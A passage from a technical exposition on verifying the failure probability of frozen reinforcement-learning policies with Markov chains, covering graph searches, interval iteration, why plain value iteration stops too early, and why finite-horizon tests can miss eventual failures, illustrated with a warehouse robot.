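Two states belong to the same strongly connected component if each can reach the other. Under both policies, the components are {S}, {W1, W2}, {D} and {U}. A component that no arrow leaves is called a closed class, also called a bottom strongly connected component. Here the closed classes are {D} and {U}. The component {W1, W2} is not closed because an arrow leads from W2 to U.

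Tarjan's 1972 algorithm finds all the components in a single depth-first search. The program numbers the states as it discovers them and puts them on a stack. For each state, it records the lowest-numbered state on the stack to which the search has found a way back. If that is the state itself when the search has finished with it, the program removes it and everything above it from the stack as one component. Under policy A, the program numbers S, W1 and W2 in turn. From W2 it visits U and D, which lead nowhere else, and removes each as a separate component. W2 has an arrow back to W1, so it stays on the stack until the program has finished with W1. The program then removes W1 and W2 together as one component, and finally removes S.

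The running time is proportional to the number of states plus the number of transitions. The program completes each component only after completing all the other components reachable from it. It can therefore record, as it completes each component, whether that component leads to a failure, to safety or to both. This single pass can replace both backward searches.

The first step in proving that a finite chain ends in a closed class with probability 1 is to show that every state has a path to a closed class. If a state's component is not closed, some arrow leads from it to another component, and no path leads back, since otherwise the two would be one component. There are finitely many components, so a path that continues in this way must reach a closed one.

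The second part turns these paths into a probability. Let $m$ be a number of steps that is enough to reach a closed class from any state, and let $\eta$ be the smallest positive transition probability. Wherever the chain is, it enters a closed class within the next $m$ steps with probability at least $\eta^m$. The probability that it is still outside all closed classes after $n$ blocks of $m$ steps is therefore at most

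$$(1-\eta^m)^n,$$

which tends to 0 as $n$ grows. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, prove a more general version in which the choice of actions is still open. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, checked that version with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every logical step of a proof.

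Because the chain never leaves an unsafe state, each unsafe state is a closed class by itself. Every other closed class lies in the safe-forever set. With probability 1, a run therefore either fails or enters the safe-forever set, so a run from a state that cannot reach that set eventually fails with probability 1. Under policy B, a run could alternate between W1 and W2 forever, but the probability of this is the limit of $0.999^n$, which is 0.

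The bound greatly overestimates the number of steps needed. For policy A, $m = 2$ and $\eta = 0.001$, so the bound guarantees an undecided probability of at most 0.1% only after 13.8 million steps, but 4,600 steps are enough from any state. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes the same pattern in general, where an exponential bound is known in advance but convergence is typically much faster in practice.

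### The linear equations and their false solutions

The remaining states satisfy the same one-step relation as in the recursion, but with the same unknown on both sides:

$$h_\infty(s) = \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s,s')\,h_\infty(s').$$

Let $Q$ be the matrix of transition probabilities among the remaining states, and let $b$ hold each state's probability of moving in one step to a state with $h_\infty = 1$, which includes every unsafe state. If $x$ is the vector of unknowns and $I$ the identity matrix, then

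$$x = Qx + b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = (I-Q)^{-1}b.$$

The chain eventually leaves the remaining states with probability 1. The entries of $Q^n$ are the probabilities of still being among them after $n$ steps, so they tend to 0. The inverse therefore exists, and the equations have exactly one solution.

For policy A, with the value of D fixed at 0, the equations are

$$x_{W2} = 0.001 + 0.997\,x_{W1}, \qquad x_{W1} = x_{W2}, \qquad x_S = 0.6\,x_{W1}.$$

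Substituting the second equation into the first gives $0.003\,x_{W2} = 0.001$, so $h_\infty(W2) = 1/3$ and $h_\infty(S) = 0.2$. The value $1/3$ is the fraction of departures from the loop that are collisions. For policy B, W1 and W2 already have the value 1, so $h_\infty(S) = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$.

Now suppose the tester skips step 1 and writes an equation for every state except U. The equation for the dock is $x_D = x_D$, which any number satisfies. If the solver picks the value $c$, the others follow:

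| | True value | Solution with $x_D = c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A, W2 | 1/3 | $(1 + 2c)/3$ |
| Policy A, S | 0.2 | $0.2 + 0.8c$ |
| Policy B, W2 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy B, S | 0.6 | $0.6 + 0.4c$ |

With $c = 1$, every state has the value 1, which solves the equations for any chain because the probabilities out of each state add up to 1. More generally, any constant value on a closed class that does not contain the target satisfies the equations there, as Xuan and Wang (2026) point out in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*.

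The true probabilities are the smallest non-negative solution, and *On reachability of Markov decision processes* (Li, Guo and Guo, 2023) starts from this result. To see why it holds, take any non-negative solution $y$ that equals 1 on the unsafe set. It is at least as large as $h_0$ in every state. Averaging over the next state preserves this order and leaves $y$ unchanged, so $y$ is at least as large as every $h_k$, and therefore as their limit, which gives the true probabilities. A linear program could search for the smallest solution directly, but Haddad and Monmege write that such exact methods seem unable to scale to large systems.

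False solutions can do more harm when someone is looking for the safest policy. In an example by Li and colleagues, an agent in either of two states can stay put forever or go straight to failure. The best policy stays and never fails. But assigning both states the value 1, which is correct for the policy that always fails, also solves the equations for the lowest achievable failure probability. Their remedy is again a graph search, which finds all the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever and fixes their values at 0.

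For a frozen policy, step 1 alone makes the solution unique. Without step 2, policy B's equations still give W2 the value 1, from $0.001\,x_{W2} = 0.001$. Step 2 produces that 1 without arithmetic, so rounding errors cannot turn it into 0.9999. It also reduces policy B's system from three unknowns to one.

### When plain iteration stops too early

Solving the equations by elimination can take time proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns, which is too slow for a million states, so model checkers usually use iterative methods. One such method, value iteration, repeats the recursion from the previous section until no value changes by more than a small tolerance in one round.

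The error can be much larger than the change between rounds. Under policy B, with a tolerance of 0.000001 and no graph search beforehand, the program stops after 13,811 rounds. The value at W2 is then about 0.999 and the true value is 1, so the error is about 0.001, a thousand times the tolerance. This happens because the collision risk is one in a thousand per pass, so each new pass closes only a thousandth of the remaining gap.

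An error of 0.001 would not change a verdict at a 5% threshold, but the error can be much larger when failures are rarer. If the risk per pass were one in a million, the first round would change W2's value by exactly 0.000001, and the program would stop there. It would report a collision probability of 0.000001 at W2 and 0 at S, although the true values would still be 1 and 0.6. The stopping rule is therefore least reliable for policies that rarely fail, which are the ones most likely to reach a safety test.

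Haddad and Monmege demonstrated the failure in PRISM on a chain of 21 states. The process starts in the middle and moves toward one of two ends, but at each later step it returns to the middle with probability one half. By symmetry, it reaches each end with probability 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.001, PRISM stopped after 10 rounds and gave a probability of 0.000977. With its alternative stopping rule, based on relative change, it stopped after 780 rounds and gave 0.198. Both times PRISM reported convergence without a warning. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* repeats the test on a 41-state example, where the model checker MRMC returned 0 and PRISM returned about 0.1943.

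### Bounds from both sides

Plain iteration approaches the answer only from below. Interval iteration, the method that Haddad and Monmege propose, adds a second sequence from above. It starts at 0 on the safe-forever set and at 1 everywhere else, and each round applies the same averaging as the recursion. After $H$ rounds, the upper value is the probability of not yet having reached the safe-forever set. If $g_H(s)$ is the probability of having reached that set within $H$ steps, then

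$$h_H(s) \;\le\; h_\infty(s) \;\le\; 1 - g_H(s).$$

The upper bound holds because a run that has reached the safe-forever set can never fail. The gap between the bounds is the probability that the run is still in an undecided state at step $H$, which tends to 0 in a finite chain as $H$ grows. The program stops when the gap is small enough, and the true value lies between the bounds. On the 21-state chain, this took 10,548 rounds and gave an interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005.

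For the warehouse, starting from S, the bounds are:

| $H$ | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7% to 54.5% | 2.9% to 60% |
| 1,000 | 15.5% to 28.9% | 23.6% to 60% |
| 5,000 | 19.99% to 20.02% | 55.1% to 60% |

After 100 steps, the robot has docked in 45.5% of policy A's runs, which gives the upper bound of 54.5%. The interval contains 5%, so 100 steps are not enough to decide whether policy A meets that limit on the eventual probability. At 1,000 steps the whole interval lies above 5%, so the tester can reject the policy without a more exact figure. Policy B's upper bound is exact from the first step, because its robot docks immediately or never.

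Interval iteration also depends on step 1. If D's upper bound started at 1 instead of 0, it would stay at 1, and so would the upper bound for every other state. Policy A's interval would then narrow only to 20%–100%. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes the corresponding problem for models with open choices, where the upper bound often stays at 1 unless the program first deals with the sets of states in which a policy could remain forever.

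According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions*, two groups independently discovered the two-sided stopping rule, and until then all model checkers relied on best-effort rules without a guarantee. Satisfying the two-sided rule can take many iterations. In an example from *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), interval iteration needed roughly 300,000 in both PRISM and Storm.

Rounding also introduces error because computers store probabilities with limited precision. Kohlen and colleagues round the lower sequence down and the upper sequence up, so that the true value stays inside the interval. The interval may then never shrink to the desired width, but it remains correct. They proved this for the code itself and built the code into an existing model checker, where it ran at a competitive speed. They checked the proof by machine because mistakes in this field are easy to miss. For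 example, the published pseudocode of a later algorithm with similar guarantees left out a detail, and the omission caused trouble on only 1 of 78 benchmark models.

In an infinite chain, both bounds remain valid but the gap between them may never close. Suppose the state is a counter that starts at 1, goes up by one with probability 2/3 and down by one with probability 1/3, and that 0 is unsafe. Every value has a path to 0, so the safe-forever set is empty and step 2 would give every state an eventual probability of 1. The true probability from 1 is 1/2, because the counter tends to rise and may never reach 0. The lower bound rises towards 1/2 and the upper bound stays at 1.

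In *Quantitative Reachability Properties Beyond Decisiveness*, Faure, Finkel and Ye (2026) study the infinite chains in which the gap closes. These are the decisive chains, which with probability 1 reach either the target or a state that cannot lead to it. For several families of decisive chains, they compute in advance a horizon at which the gap is at most $\varepsilon$. This horizon grows no faster than the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, so each additional decimal place of accuracy requires at most a fixed number of extra steps. Every finite chain is decisive, by the proof above.

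### Which arrows exist

The two searches depend only on which arrows exist, not on their probabilities. If policy B's collision risk fell from one in a thousand to one in a trillion per pass, the eventual probability would still be exactly 1 from W1 and W2 and 0.6 from S. Lowering the risk changes these values only if it removes the last arrow from the loop to U. The loop is then a closed class, and the eventual probability from S drops from 0.6 to 0.

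The finite-horizon probability has no such jump and falls smoothly to 0 as the risk does. With a risk of one in a trillion, the probability of a collision within 100 steps is about 0.000000003%. To compute the eventual probability, however, the tester has to know whether a tiny transition probability is exactly zero. A program that saves memory by dropping very improbable transitions can change the answer from 60% to 0, and a tester who learns the transitions from sampled runs may never see the rare ones.

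An extra arrow can also lower the eventual probability. Policy A differs from policy B by a single arrow, from W2 to D, which lowers the value at W2 from 1 to 1/3. The arrow's probability also matters. If the robot docked with a probability of only one in a billion per pass, the value at W2 would fall only slightly below 1, to about 0.999999.

This explains why the rule for picking actions can matter so much. Most policy networks for discrete actions produce a score $z_a$ for each action $a$ and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

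$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b} e^{z_b}}.$$

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every available action has a positive probability. If the policy samples from these probabilities, its transition graph contains the arrows of every available action in every state. The greedy policy's graph contains only the arrows of the highest-scoring action in each state.

In a variant of the warehouse, the robot never docks from W2. It can return to W1 by a wide aisle, which is always safe, or by a shortcut, where it collides with probability 0.1. The network scores the wide aisle 10 points higher than the shortcut. The greedy policy never takes the shortcut, so the loop is a closed class and the eventual collision probability from S is 0. The sampling policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.000045 on each pass. Its collision probability within 100 steps is about 0.013%,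 but its eventual collision probability is 60%.

The trained network for Crazy Climber shows the same jump between greedy and sampled actions.

A softmax policy's graph always includes the arrows of every action, so it does not depend on the policy's weights. The states with an eventual probability of exactly 0 are therefore the same for every softmax policy in a given environment, trained or untrained, and so are the states with exactly 1. Training can change only the values in between, so evaluating a softmax policy by its exact zeros and ones mostly evaluates the environment. A state has the value 0 only if no sequence of actions can lead from it to a failure, which is a very strict requirement.

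In single-precision arithmetic, the exponential of a number below about −104 rounds to zero. If an action's score is more than about 104 below the best one, the program therefore gives it probability zero and the graph has no arrow for it, although the formula gives it a positive probability. The tester should build the chain from the probabilities that the deployed program uses.

### Deciding whether a failure was avoidable

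Step 1 can show that a frozen policy might fail from a given state, but not whether a different policy would do better there. Schmalz and Jain (2026) study this second question in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*. They call a state safe if at least one policy never fails from it, whatever the environment does. Whether a state is safe depends only on the arrows, so their models contain no probabilities. If the warehouse robot could always choose the dock at S, then S would be safe in their sense, although a collision is possible from it under both A and B.

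A tester can use the safety of individual states to locate faults in a trained policy. A fault is an action that the policy takes in a safe state and that may lead to a state where no policy can guarantee safety. To find where the avoidable mistake occurred, the tester finds a path on which the policy fails and determines which states along it are safe.

A backward search also answers this question. It adds a state to the unsafe region once every action there may lead into that region. Its running time is linear in the number of transitions, the best worst case among the algorithms Schmalz and Jain compare. But it ran out of memory on their benchmarks, which have up to 80 integer variables, because it must first list all the failure states. A compact symbolic representation of those states also grew too large after a few steps.

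Searching forwards from the state in question avoids that list. An earlier algorithm, TarjanSafe, explores one action after another and uses Tarjan's method to recognise cycles in which the system can stay safe. It is often fast because it can stop as soon as it finds one safe policy. But Schmalz and Jain show that it can explore the same states repeatedly. In their example, a graph with 30 layers has 62 states but more than a billion paths, and TarjanSafe has to follow every path.

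The paper's own algorithm, iPI, starts with a candidate policy and changes the policy's action in a state only after finding that the action may lead to an unsafe state. Its worst-case running time is polynomial in the size of the model. In the experiments, iPI decided almost all cases within a second and was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the older benchmarks. Its running time grew exponentially more slowly than TarjanSafe's on safe states in a version of the game Flappy Bird where the bird circles through the course indefinitely.

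### Evaluation without a model

All these searches need a model of the environment, but reinforcement-learning algorithms often estimate values from observed transitions instead. After a move from $s$ to $s'$, they shift the estimate for $s$ slightly towards the estimate for $s'$. Without discounting, this method can converge to the false solutions of the linear equations. In the warehouse, the dock leads only to itself, so its estimate never changes. If every estimate outside U starts at 50%, the estimate for S under policy A converges to 60% instead of the correct 20%.

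Xuan and Wang solve this problem in two stages. The program first estimates the discounted probability $d_\gamma$, whose equations have only one solution. Discounting leaves every arrival with a positive weight, so $d_\gamma(s)$ is zero exactly where $h_\infty(s)$ is zero. The program fixes the value at 0 wherever the estimate is below a small threshold, then estimates the undiscounted probability for the other states. The first stage replaces step 1 and doesn't need a graph.

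The method was designed for reaching a goal and tested on a grid world whose model has 60 states. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.001, the program correctly identified all 18 zero-probability states of the final policy. Its largest error in any state, across all the policies it evaluated, was 0.018. In the same example, discounting alone ranked the best policy far below a worse one. The best policy reached the goal with probability 0.780 but had a discounted value of 0.017, while the worse one reached it with probability 0.675 and had a discounted value of 0.404.

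The threshold is a weak point in a safety test. The result is guaranteed to be exact only if the threshold is lower than the smallest positive discounted probability, which a tester without a model does not know. Suppose policy B's collision risk were one in ten thousand per pass. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted probability at W2 would be 0.00097. If the threshold were 0.001, the program would set S, W1 and W2 to 0 and report no risk for a policy whose eventual collision probability from S is still 60%.

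This kind of error is cautious when the target is a goal, because it makes the policy look worse than it is, but it hides a risk when the target is a failure. A discount factor of 0.99 would raise the value at W2 to about 0.005 and avoid the mistake in this case, but Xuan and Wang note that a higher factor also slows the first stage.

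## Why a policy can pass one test and fail the other

In the 100-step test, a run counts as safe if the robot is still moving between W1 and W2 when the test ends. Some of these runs later end in a collision, and these later collisions account for the whole difference between the finite-horizon probability and the eventual one. The difference depends on how many runs are still undecided at the horizon and how likely they are to collide afterwards.

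### The gap formula

Suppose a run fails for the first time after step $H$. At step $H$ it must be in an undecided state, because it has not failed yet and a run in the safe-forever set never fails. If that state is $x$, the run goes on to fail with probability $h_\infty(x)$, whatever happened earlier. Adding up the undecided states gives

$$h_\infty(s) - h_H(s) = \sum_{x\ \text{undecided}} \Pr(X_H = x \mid X_0 = s)\,h_\infty(x).$$

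The right-hand side equals the probability $u_H(s)$ that the run is still undecided at step $H$, multiplied by the average probability that a run undecided at that step eventually fails.

At step 100, every undecided warehouse run is in W2. Under policy B, 57.1% of runs are there and all of them eventually collide, so the gap is 57.1 percentage points. Under policy A, 51.8% are there but a third of them eventually collide, so the gap is 17.3 points. The policies leave similar shares of runs undecided, but policy A has the smaller gap because most of its undecided runs end in docking instead of a collision.

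### How fast the undecided probability falls

Let $R$ be the matrix of transition probabilities among the undecided states. The undecided probability $u_H(s)$ is the sum of row $s$ of $R^H$. Multiplying by a matrix scales certain vectors, called eigenvectors, by fixed factors called eigenvalues. When $H$ is large, the largest eigenvalue of $R$, $\rho$, dominates. It is below 1 here because every undecided state has a path out. In the simplest case, $u_H(s)$ is then multiplied by about $\rho$ at each step.

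In many chains, the distribution of still-undecided runs across states also settles into a stable pattern, called the quasi-stationary distribution. According to *Representation and Characterization of Quasistationary Distributions for Markov Chains* (2024), the idea goes back to Wright's 1931 work on gene frequencies, and Bartlett later coined the name. In 1965, Darroch and Seneta worked out the theory for finite chains in the irreducible case, where every undecided state can reach every other (Colonius and Rasmussen, 2020, *Quasi-ergodic limits for finite absorbing Markov chains*).

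Write $\mu$ for the quasi-stationary distribution. *Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) shows that a chain started from $\mu$ is still undecided after $k$ steps with probability exactly $\rho^k$. For a chain started from a single state $s$, *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) gives a long-run approximation, which turns the gap formula into

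$$h_\infty(s) - h_H(s) \approx \rho^H\,c(s) \sum_{x\ \text{undecided}} \mu(x)\,h_\infty(x).$$

The factor $c(s)$ depends only on the starting state, so the starting state affects the size of the gap but not the rate at which it closes.

The approximation also requires the chain to be aperiodic, meaning that it does not cycle through groups of states in a fixed order. *Analytic-geometric methods for finite Markov chains with applications to quasi-stationarity* (2019) proves convergence to $\mu$ for chains that are irreducible and aperiodic. The warehouse loop is periodic. A working robot that started in S is in W2 at every even step and in W1 at every odd one, so its position never settles into a fixed distribution. Because of this alternation, the matrix has $-\rho$ as an eigenvalue as well as $\rho$.

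Looking at the chain every two steps removes the problem. The undecided probability then falls by a factor of 0.999 per two steps under policy B and 0.997 under policy A. For even horizons of at least 2, the gaps starting from S are exactly

$$\text{A: } 0.2 \times 0.997^{(H-2)/2}, \qquad \text{B: } 0.6 \times 0.999^{(H-2)/2}.$$

Policy A's gap halves about every 460 steps and policy B's about every 1,390. To bring the gap below one percentage point, a test would need about 2,000 steps for policy A and 8,200 for policy B.

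The same pattern is familiar to biologists who study extinction. *Network impact on persistence in a finite population dynamic diffusion model* (2014), which applies a population model to a seed-exchange network, notes that extinction can be almost certain in the long run but unlikely within a realistic number of generations. It adds that the quasi-stationary distribution describes a process in practice only if the process approaches that distribution much faster than it dies out.

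With infinitely many states, even the decay rate can depend on how the process starts. *Domains of attraction of quasi-stationary distributions for an absorbed random walk* (2026) describes a random walk with a family of quasi-stationary distributions, each with its own decay rate. If the starting distribution covers only finitely many states, the walk approaches the quasi-stationary distribution with the fastest decay. Some starting distributions that cover infinitely many states lead to ones with slower decay.

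### Where late failures come from

The hazard rate, $r_t = \Pr(T = t+1 \mid T > t)$, is the probability of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. A run that starts outside the unsafe set survives $H$ steps if it survives each one in turn, so

$$1 - h_H(s) = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} (1 - r_t).$$

A 100-step test depends only on the first 100 hazard rates, while the eventual probability depends on all of them. If no single rate equals 1, the eventual probability is below 1 exactly when the sum of all the rates is finite. A policy can fail late because a small hazard keeps recurring, because the hazard is more than $H$ steps away, or because the system drifts slowly into danger.

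Policy B has a small recurring hazard. Once its robot is working, each pass through W2 carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of collision, and the robot never stops making passes. The hazard is present from the third step on, so a 100-step test detects it but includes only 49 of those passes.

A hazard can lie beyond the horizon. Suppose a robot at S either docks, with probability 0.4, or leaves, with probability 0.6, on a supply run through 150 states in a row, the last of which leads to a broken ramp where it crashes. The probability of a crash is 0 for every horizon up to 150 steps and 60% from step 151 on. No number of 100-step trials from S could reveal the ramp, but a search of the transition graph finds it easily. In *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes*, Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2025) sort states into levels by their shortest distance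 to a state whose outcome is already fixed, and they note that a transition can lower the level by at most one. The same holds for distances to the unsafe set alone, so if the shortest path from $s$ to a failure has more than $H$ steps, then $h_H(s) = 0$.

The third cause is a gradual change in the state. Suppose a robot's estimate of its position slips by one centimetre with probability 0.05 at each step, nothing corrects the error, and the tenth slip makes the robot hit a shelf. The probability of a collision is 2.8% within 100 steps, almost the same as under policies A and B, but it rises to 54.5% within 200 steps and eventually to 100%. The hazard rate starts at 0 and climbs towards 5% as the slips accumulate. The robot's action may look acceptable in every state, so a step-wise check would miss this kind of failure.

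Drift can also make the largest eigenvalue misleading. In each of the ten undecided states the robot stays put with probability 0.95, so $\rho = 0.95$, and $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.6%. Yet 97.2% of runs are still undecided at step 100. The chain is reducible because the robot can never return to a smaller error, and the robot must pass through ten stages with the same decay rate. This multiplies the geometric decay by a factor that grows like $H^9$. Colonius and Rasmussen analyse such combinations of exponential and polynomial growth along the paths of reducible chains. A tester who estimated the gap from $\rho$ alone would wrongly conclude that a 100-step test was nearly complete.

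### Trained walking policies

In *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, Talele and Byl (2019) found a small recurring hazard in trained networks. They used a common reinforcement-learning algorithm to train a simulated walker with a torso, two thighs and two shins, then froze the policy and always took its most probable action. They recorded the walker's state each time its left foot touched the ground, and simulated every possible push from each recorded state. If the state at the next footfall differed enough from all those already recorded, they added it. The resulting chain for one policy had 28,757 states, including a single state for all failures.

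They then calculated the largest eigenvalue of the chain without the failure state, which is the second largest of the full chain. This eigenvalue is the probability of another successful step once the effect of the walker's starting position has faded. One minus the eigenvalue is the hazard rate, and the mean time to a fall is the reciprocal of that rate. The policy had trained without pushes, and the walker appeared never to fall on undisturbed flat ground. The mean time to a fall was about 32 steps with a strong push in 60% of gait cycles and about 117 steps with a push in 20%.

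If falls follow this geometric pattern, the probability of a fall within ten steps is about 27% with frequent pushes and 8% with rare ones. The probability of an eventual fall is 100% in both cases. Making pushes rarer lowers the ten-step probability but only delays the fall.

The eigenvalue estimate can be inaccurate when falls come early. In *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2020), the estimate for another walking policy was 110.2 steps to failure, but 2,500 simulated runs lasted 85 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 80. The standard error of that average is only 1.6 steps, so chance cannot explain the difference. According to the paper, the estimate should improve for more stable walkers. The standard deviation is close to the mean, as in a geometric distribution, so the spread does fit a roughly constant hazard rate.

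No published study appears to report both a finite-horizon and an eventual probability of failure for the same trained policy; researchers usually choose one. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the verification problem over a fixed horizon, whereas Gross and Spieker stress that their method has no such limit. Talele and Byl come closest to reporting both, since a hazard rate gives an approximate probability of failure for every horizon. The size of the gap between the two probabilities in trained policies is therefore largely unknown, and the evidence that it can be large comes from constructed examples and calculations such as the one above.

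### Crossing horizons and reversed rankings

The crossing horizon is the smallest $H$ at which the finite-horizon probability $h_H(s)$ exceeds the chosen threshold. Because $h_H(s)$ rises towards the eventual probability $h_\infty(s)$ as $H$ grows, a crossing horizon exists exactly when $h_\infty(s)$ exceeds the threshold.

With a 5% limit, policy B's crossing horizon is step 175, when its 87th chance occurs, because 87 is the smallest number of chances $n$ for which $0.6\,(1-0.999^n)$ exceeds 0.05. Policy A crosses the limit at its 96th chance, on step 193. Both policies would therefore fail a 200-step test.

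Now consider a third policy, C, under which the robot never works. From S it docks at once with probability 0.96 and collides on the way with probability 0.04. Its collision probability is 4% at every horizon. With the supply run and the drifting robot included, the results are:

| | Within 100 steps | Within 200 steps | Eventually | Crossing horizon for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2.7% | 5.1% | 20% | 193 |
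| Policy B | 2.9% | 5.7% | 60% | 175 |
| Policy C | 4% | 4% | 4% | none |
| Supply run | 0% | 60% | 60% | 151 |
| Drifting robot | 2.8% | 54.5% | 100% | 111 |

Of the three warehouse policies in the table, C has the highest probability of a collision within 100 steps, although it still passes the 5% test. With no time limit, C has the lowest probability and is the only policy that meets the 5% limit. Policy B becomes more dangerous than C at step 139, and policy A at step 151. A tester who chose the safest policy from the 100-step figures would pick A and discard C.

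The crossing horizon gives the step at which a policy exceeds the limit, but not by how much the policy will eventually exceed it. Policies A and B cross 5% only 18 steps apart, although B's eventual probability is three times A's. The result also depends on the limit. If the limit were 25%, policy A would never cross it, and policy B would cross it at step 1,079.

Policy C achieves its low eventual risk by doing nothing useful. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* shows the same trade-off in a larger example. A ship has to reach a port on a windy river without hitting an island or crossing the river's boundaries, and it can anchor permanently in shallow water. If the eventual probability of an accident is limited to 5%, the best policy reaches the port with probability 8.3% and anchors with probability 86.7%. Raising the limit to 15% increases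 the probability of reaching the port to 40.1%. When the limit is too loose to have any effect, the ship never anchors. It reaches the port with probability 66.9% and otherwise has an accident.

### Why rarer failures may not help

Suppose engineers improve policy A so that both exits from the loop become ten times rarer. On each pass, the robot now collides with probability 0.0001 and docks with probability 0.0002. The probability of a collision within 100 steps falls from 2.7% to 0.29%, but the probability of an eventual collision is still 20%. The cumulative collision probability now crosses 5% at step 1,919 instead of step 193.

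If the robot collides with probability $c$ and docks with probability $d$ on each pass, then

$$h_\infty(S) = 0.6 \cdot \frac{c}{c+d}.$$

Dividing $c$ and $d$ by the same number leaves the fraction unchanged, because it depends only on their ratio. Policy A would meet a 5% limit on the eventual probability if docking were at least 11 times as likely as a collision, but it is only twice as likely. Dividing only $c$ by ten would meet the limit by lowering the eventual probability to 2.9%. Under policy B, $d$ is zero, so the fraction is 1 for every positive $c$.

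The length of a time step has a similar effect. If a tester simulates the same process in steps a tenth as long, the probability of each exit per step falls to about a tenth. A 100-step test then covers a tenth of the time and gives a much lower probability of failure. The probability of eventual failure stays about the same, because it does not depend on the unit of time.

An example in *Sound Value Iteration* has the same structure. From one state, the process moves to the target with probability 0.3 and to a dead end with probability 0.1, so it eventually reaches the target with probability $0.3/(0.3+0.1) = 0.75$. Ordinary value iteration in PRISM and Storm, with a tolerance of 0.000001, also stopped too early on this example, at 0.7248.

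The same cancelling explains the three-state example in the reach-avoid paper, where the risky action leaves the start with probability 0.1 and a fraction $\beta$ of departures end at the obstacle. For a stationary policy that takes this action with probability $\eta > 0$ at each step, the eventual probability of hitting the obstacle is

$$\frac{0.1\,\eta\,\beta}{0.1\,\eta} = \beta.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the probability within 100 steps is 4.8%, so the policy would pass the warehouse's 5% test even though its eventual probability is 50%.

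The paper's theorem on stationary policies follows from this. Let $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose the probability of eventually hitting the obstacle may be at most 9%. Any stationary policy that ever takes the risky action eventually hits the obstacle with probability 10%, so the only permitted stationary policy waits forever and never reaches the target. A policy with memory can instead make one random choice at the start. With probability 0.9 it takes the risky action at every step until it leaves, and otherwise it waits forever. It hits the obstacle with probability 9% and reaches the target with probability 81%. If the limit is set at $\beta(1-\beta)$, its advantage in reaching the target approaches 100 percentage points as $\beta$ approaches 0.

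The loss arises only when the policy also has a target to reach. When the only task is to avoid failure, the paper proves that some stationary policy is at least as safe as every other policy from every starting state. The loss may also be modest in less artificial tasks. In the river example, the optimal policy and a stationary one had the same probability of reaching the port at 3 of 12 safety levels. At the other levels, the optimal policy's probability was 0.27% to 15.96% higher in relative terms. At the level with the largest difference, the probabilities were 16.0% and 13.8%. The paper compares the optimal policy with only one stationary policy, which may not be the best stationary policy, so the true loss could be smaller.

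### When a finite test is enough

The finite-horizon probability equals the eventual probability if no run is still undecided at the horizon. Policy C's runs all end after one step, so its one-step probability of 4% is also its eventual probability. More generally, the upper bound from interval iteration equals $h_H(s) + u_H(s)$, so a policy passes the eventual test if this sum is within the limit.

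The proof that every run ends in a closed class also provides a sufficient horizon in advance. Its bound used the number of steps needed to reach a closed class. The number of undecided states, $n$, can take its place, because the shortest path to the unsafe set visits no state twice. With $p$ as the smallest positive transition probability, this gives

$$h_\infty(s) - h_H(s) \;\le\; u_H(s) \;\le\; (1-p^n)^{\lfloor H/n \rfloor}.$$

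If the chain is deterministic, $p$ equals 1 and the bound is 0 once $H$ reaches $n$. A test with as many steps as there are undecided states then gives the exact eventual probability.

For random processes, the bound is usually far too weak to use. The warehouse has three undecided states and a smallest probability of 0.001, so the bound at $H = 100$ is 99.999997%. It falls to 0.1% only after about 21 billion steps, although the actual probability falls that far within about 13,800 steps even under policy B. In a chain with 20 undecided states and a smallest probability of 0.1, the bound would take $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ steps to reach 0.1%, which is more than 400,000 years of simulation at a billion steps per second.

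The bound is tighter if the exponent is the number of levels instead of the number of states, as in Chatterjee and colleagues' version. For the warehouse, this brings the sufficient horizon back to the earlier figure of 13.8 million steps.

No general bound of this kind can avoid exponential growth, because some simple chains are that slow. Suppose a robot in a corridor of 20 positions moves forward or returns to the beginning at each step, each with probability one half, and collides if it moves forward 20 times in a row. A collision is eventually certain, but it takes about 2.1 million steps on average. The probability of a collision within 100 steps is about 0.004%, so a small recurring hazard can arise even when no single transition probability is small. It takes about 14.5 million steps for at most 0.1% of runs to remain undecided, and the bound gives 145 million, which is only ten times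 as many.

Chatterjee and colleagues avoid the slow convergence by guessing the values of a few well-chosen states. In the corridor, if a tester guesses the eventual probability at the first position and treats that position as an end point, every run finishes within 20 steps, by colliding or returning there. One more update at the first position shows whether the guess was too low or too high. For general chains, their method searches the graph to choose which states to guess, and the number of updates then grows exponentially with the square root of the number of states instead of with the number itself. They tested a practical version for models with open choices on 474 benchmark examples. It was the fastest on 86 of them, and on most of the others all methods were either very quick or about equally fast.

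A tester who has already run the recursion can get much better bounds from its results. Let $M$ be the highest eventual probability in any undecided state, and let $s^*$ be a state that has it. By the gap formula, $M \le h_H(s^*) + u_H(s^*)\,M$, and rearranging gives

$$M \le \frac{h_H(s^*)}{1-u_H(s^*)}.$$

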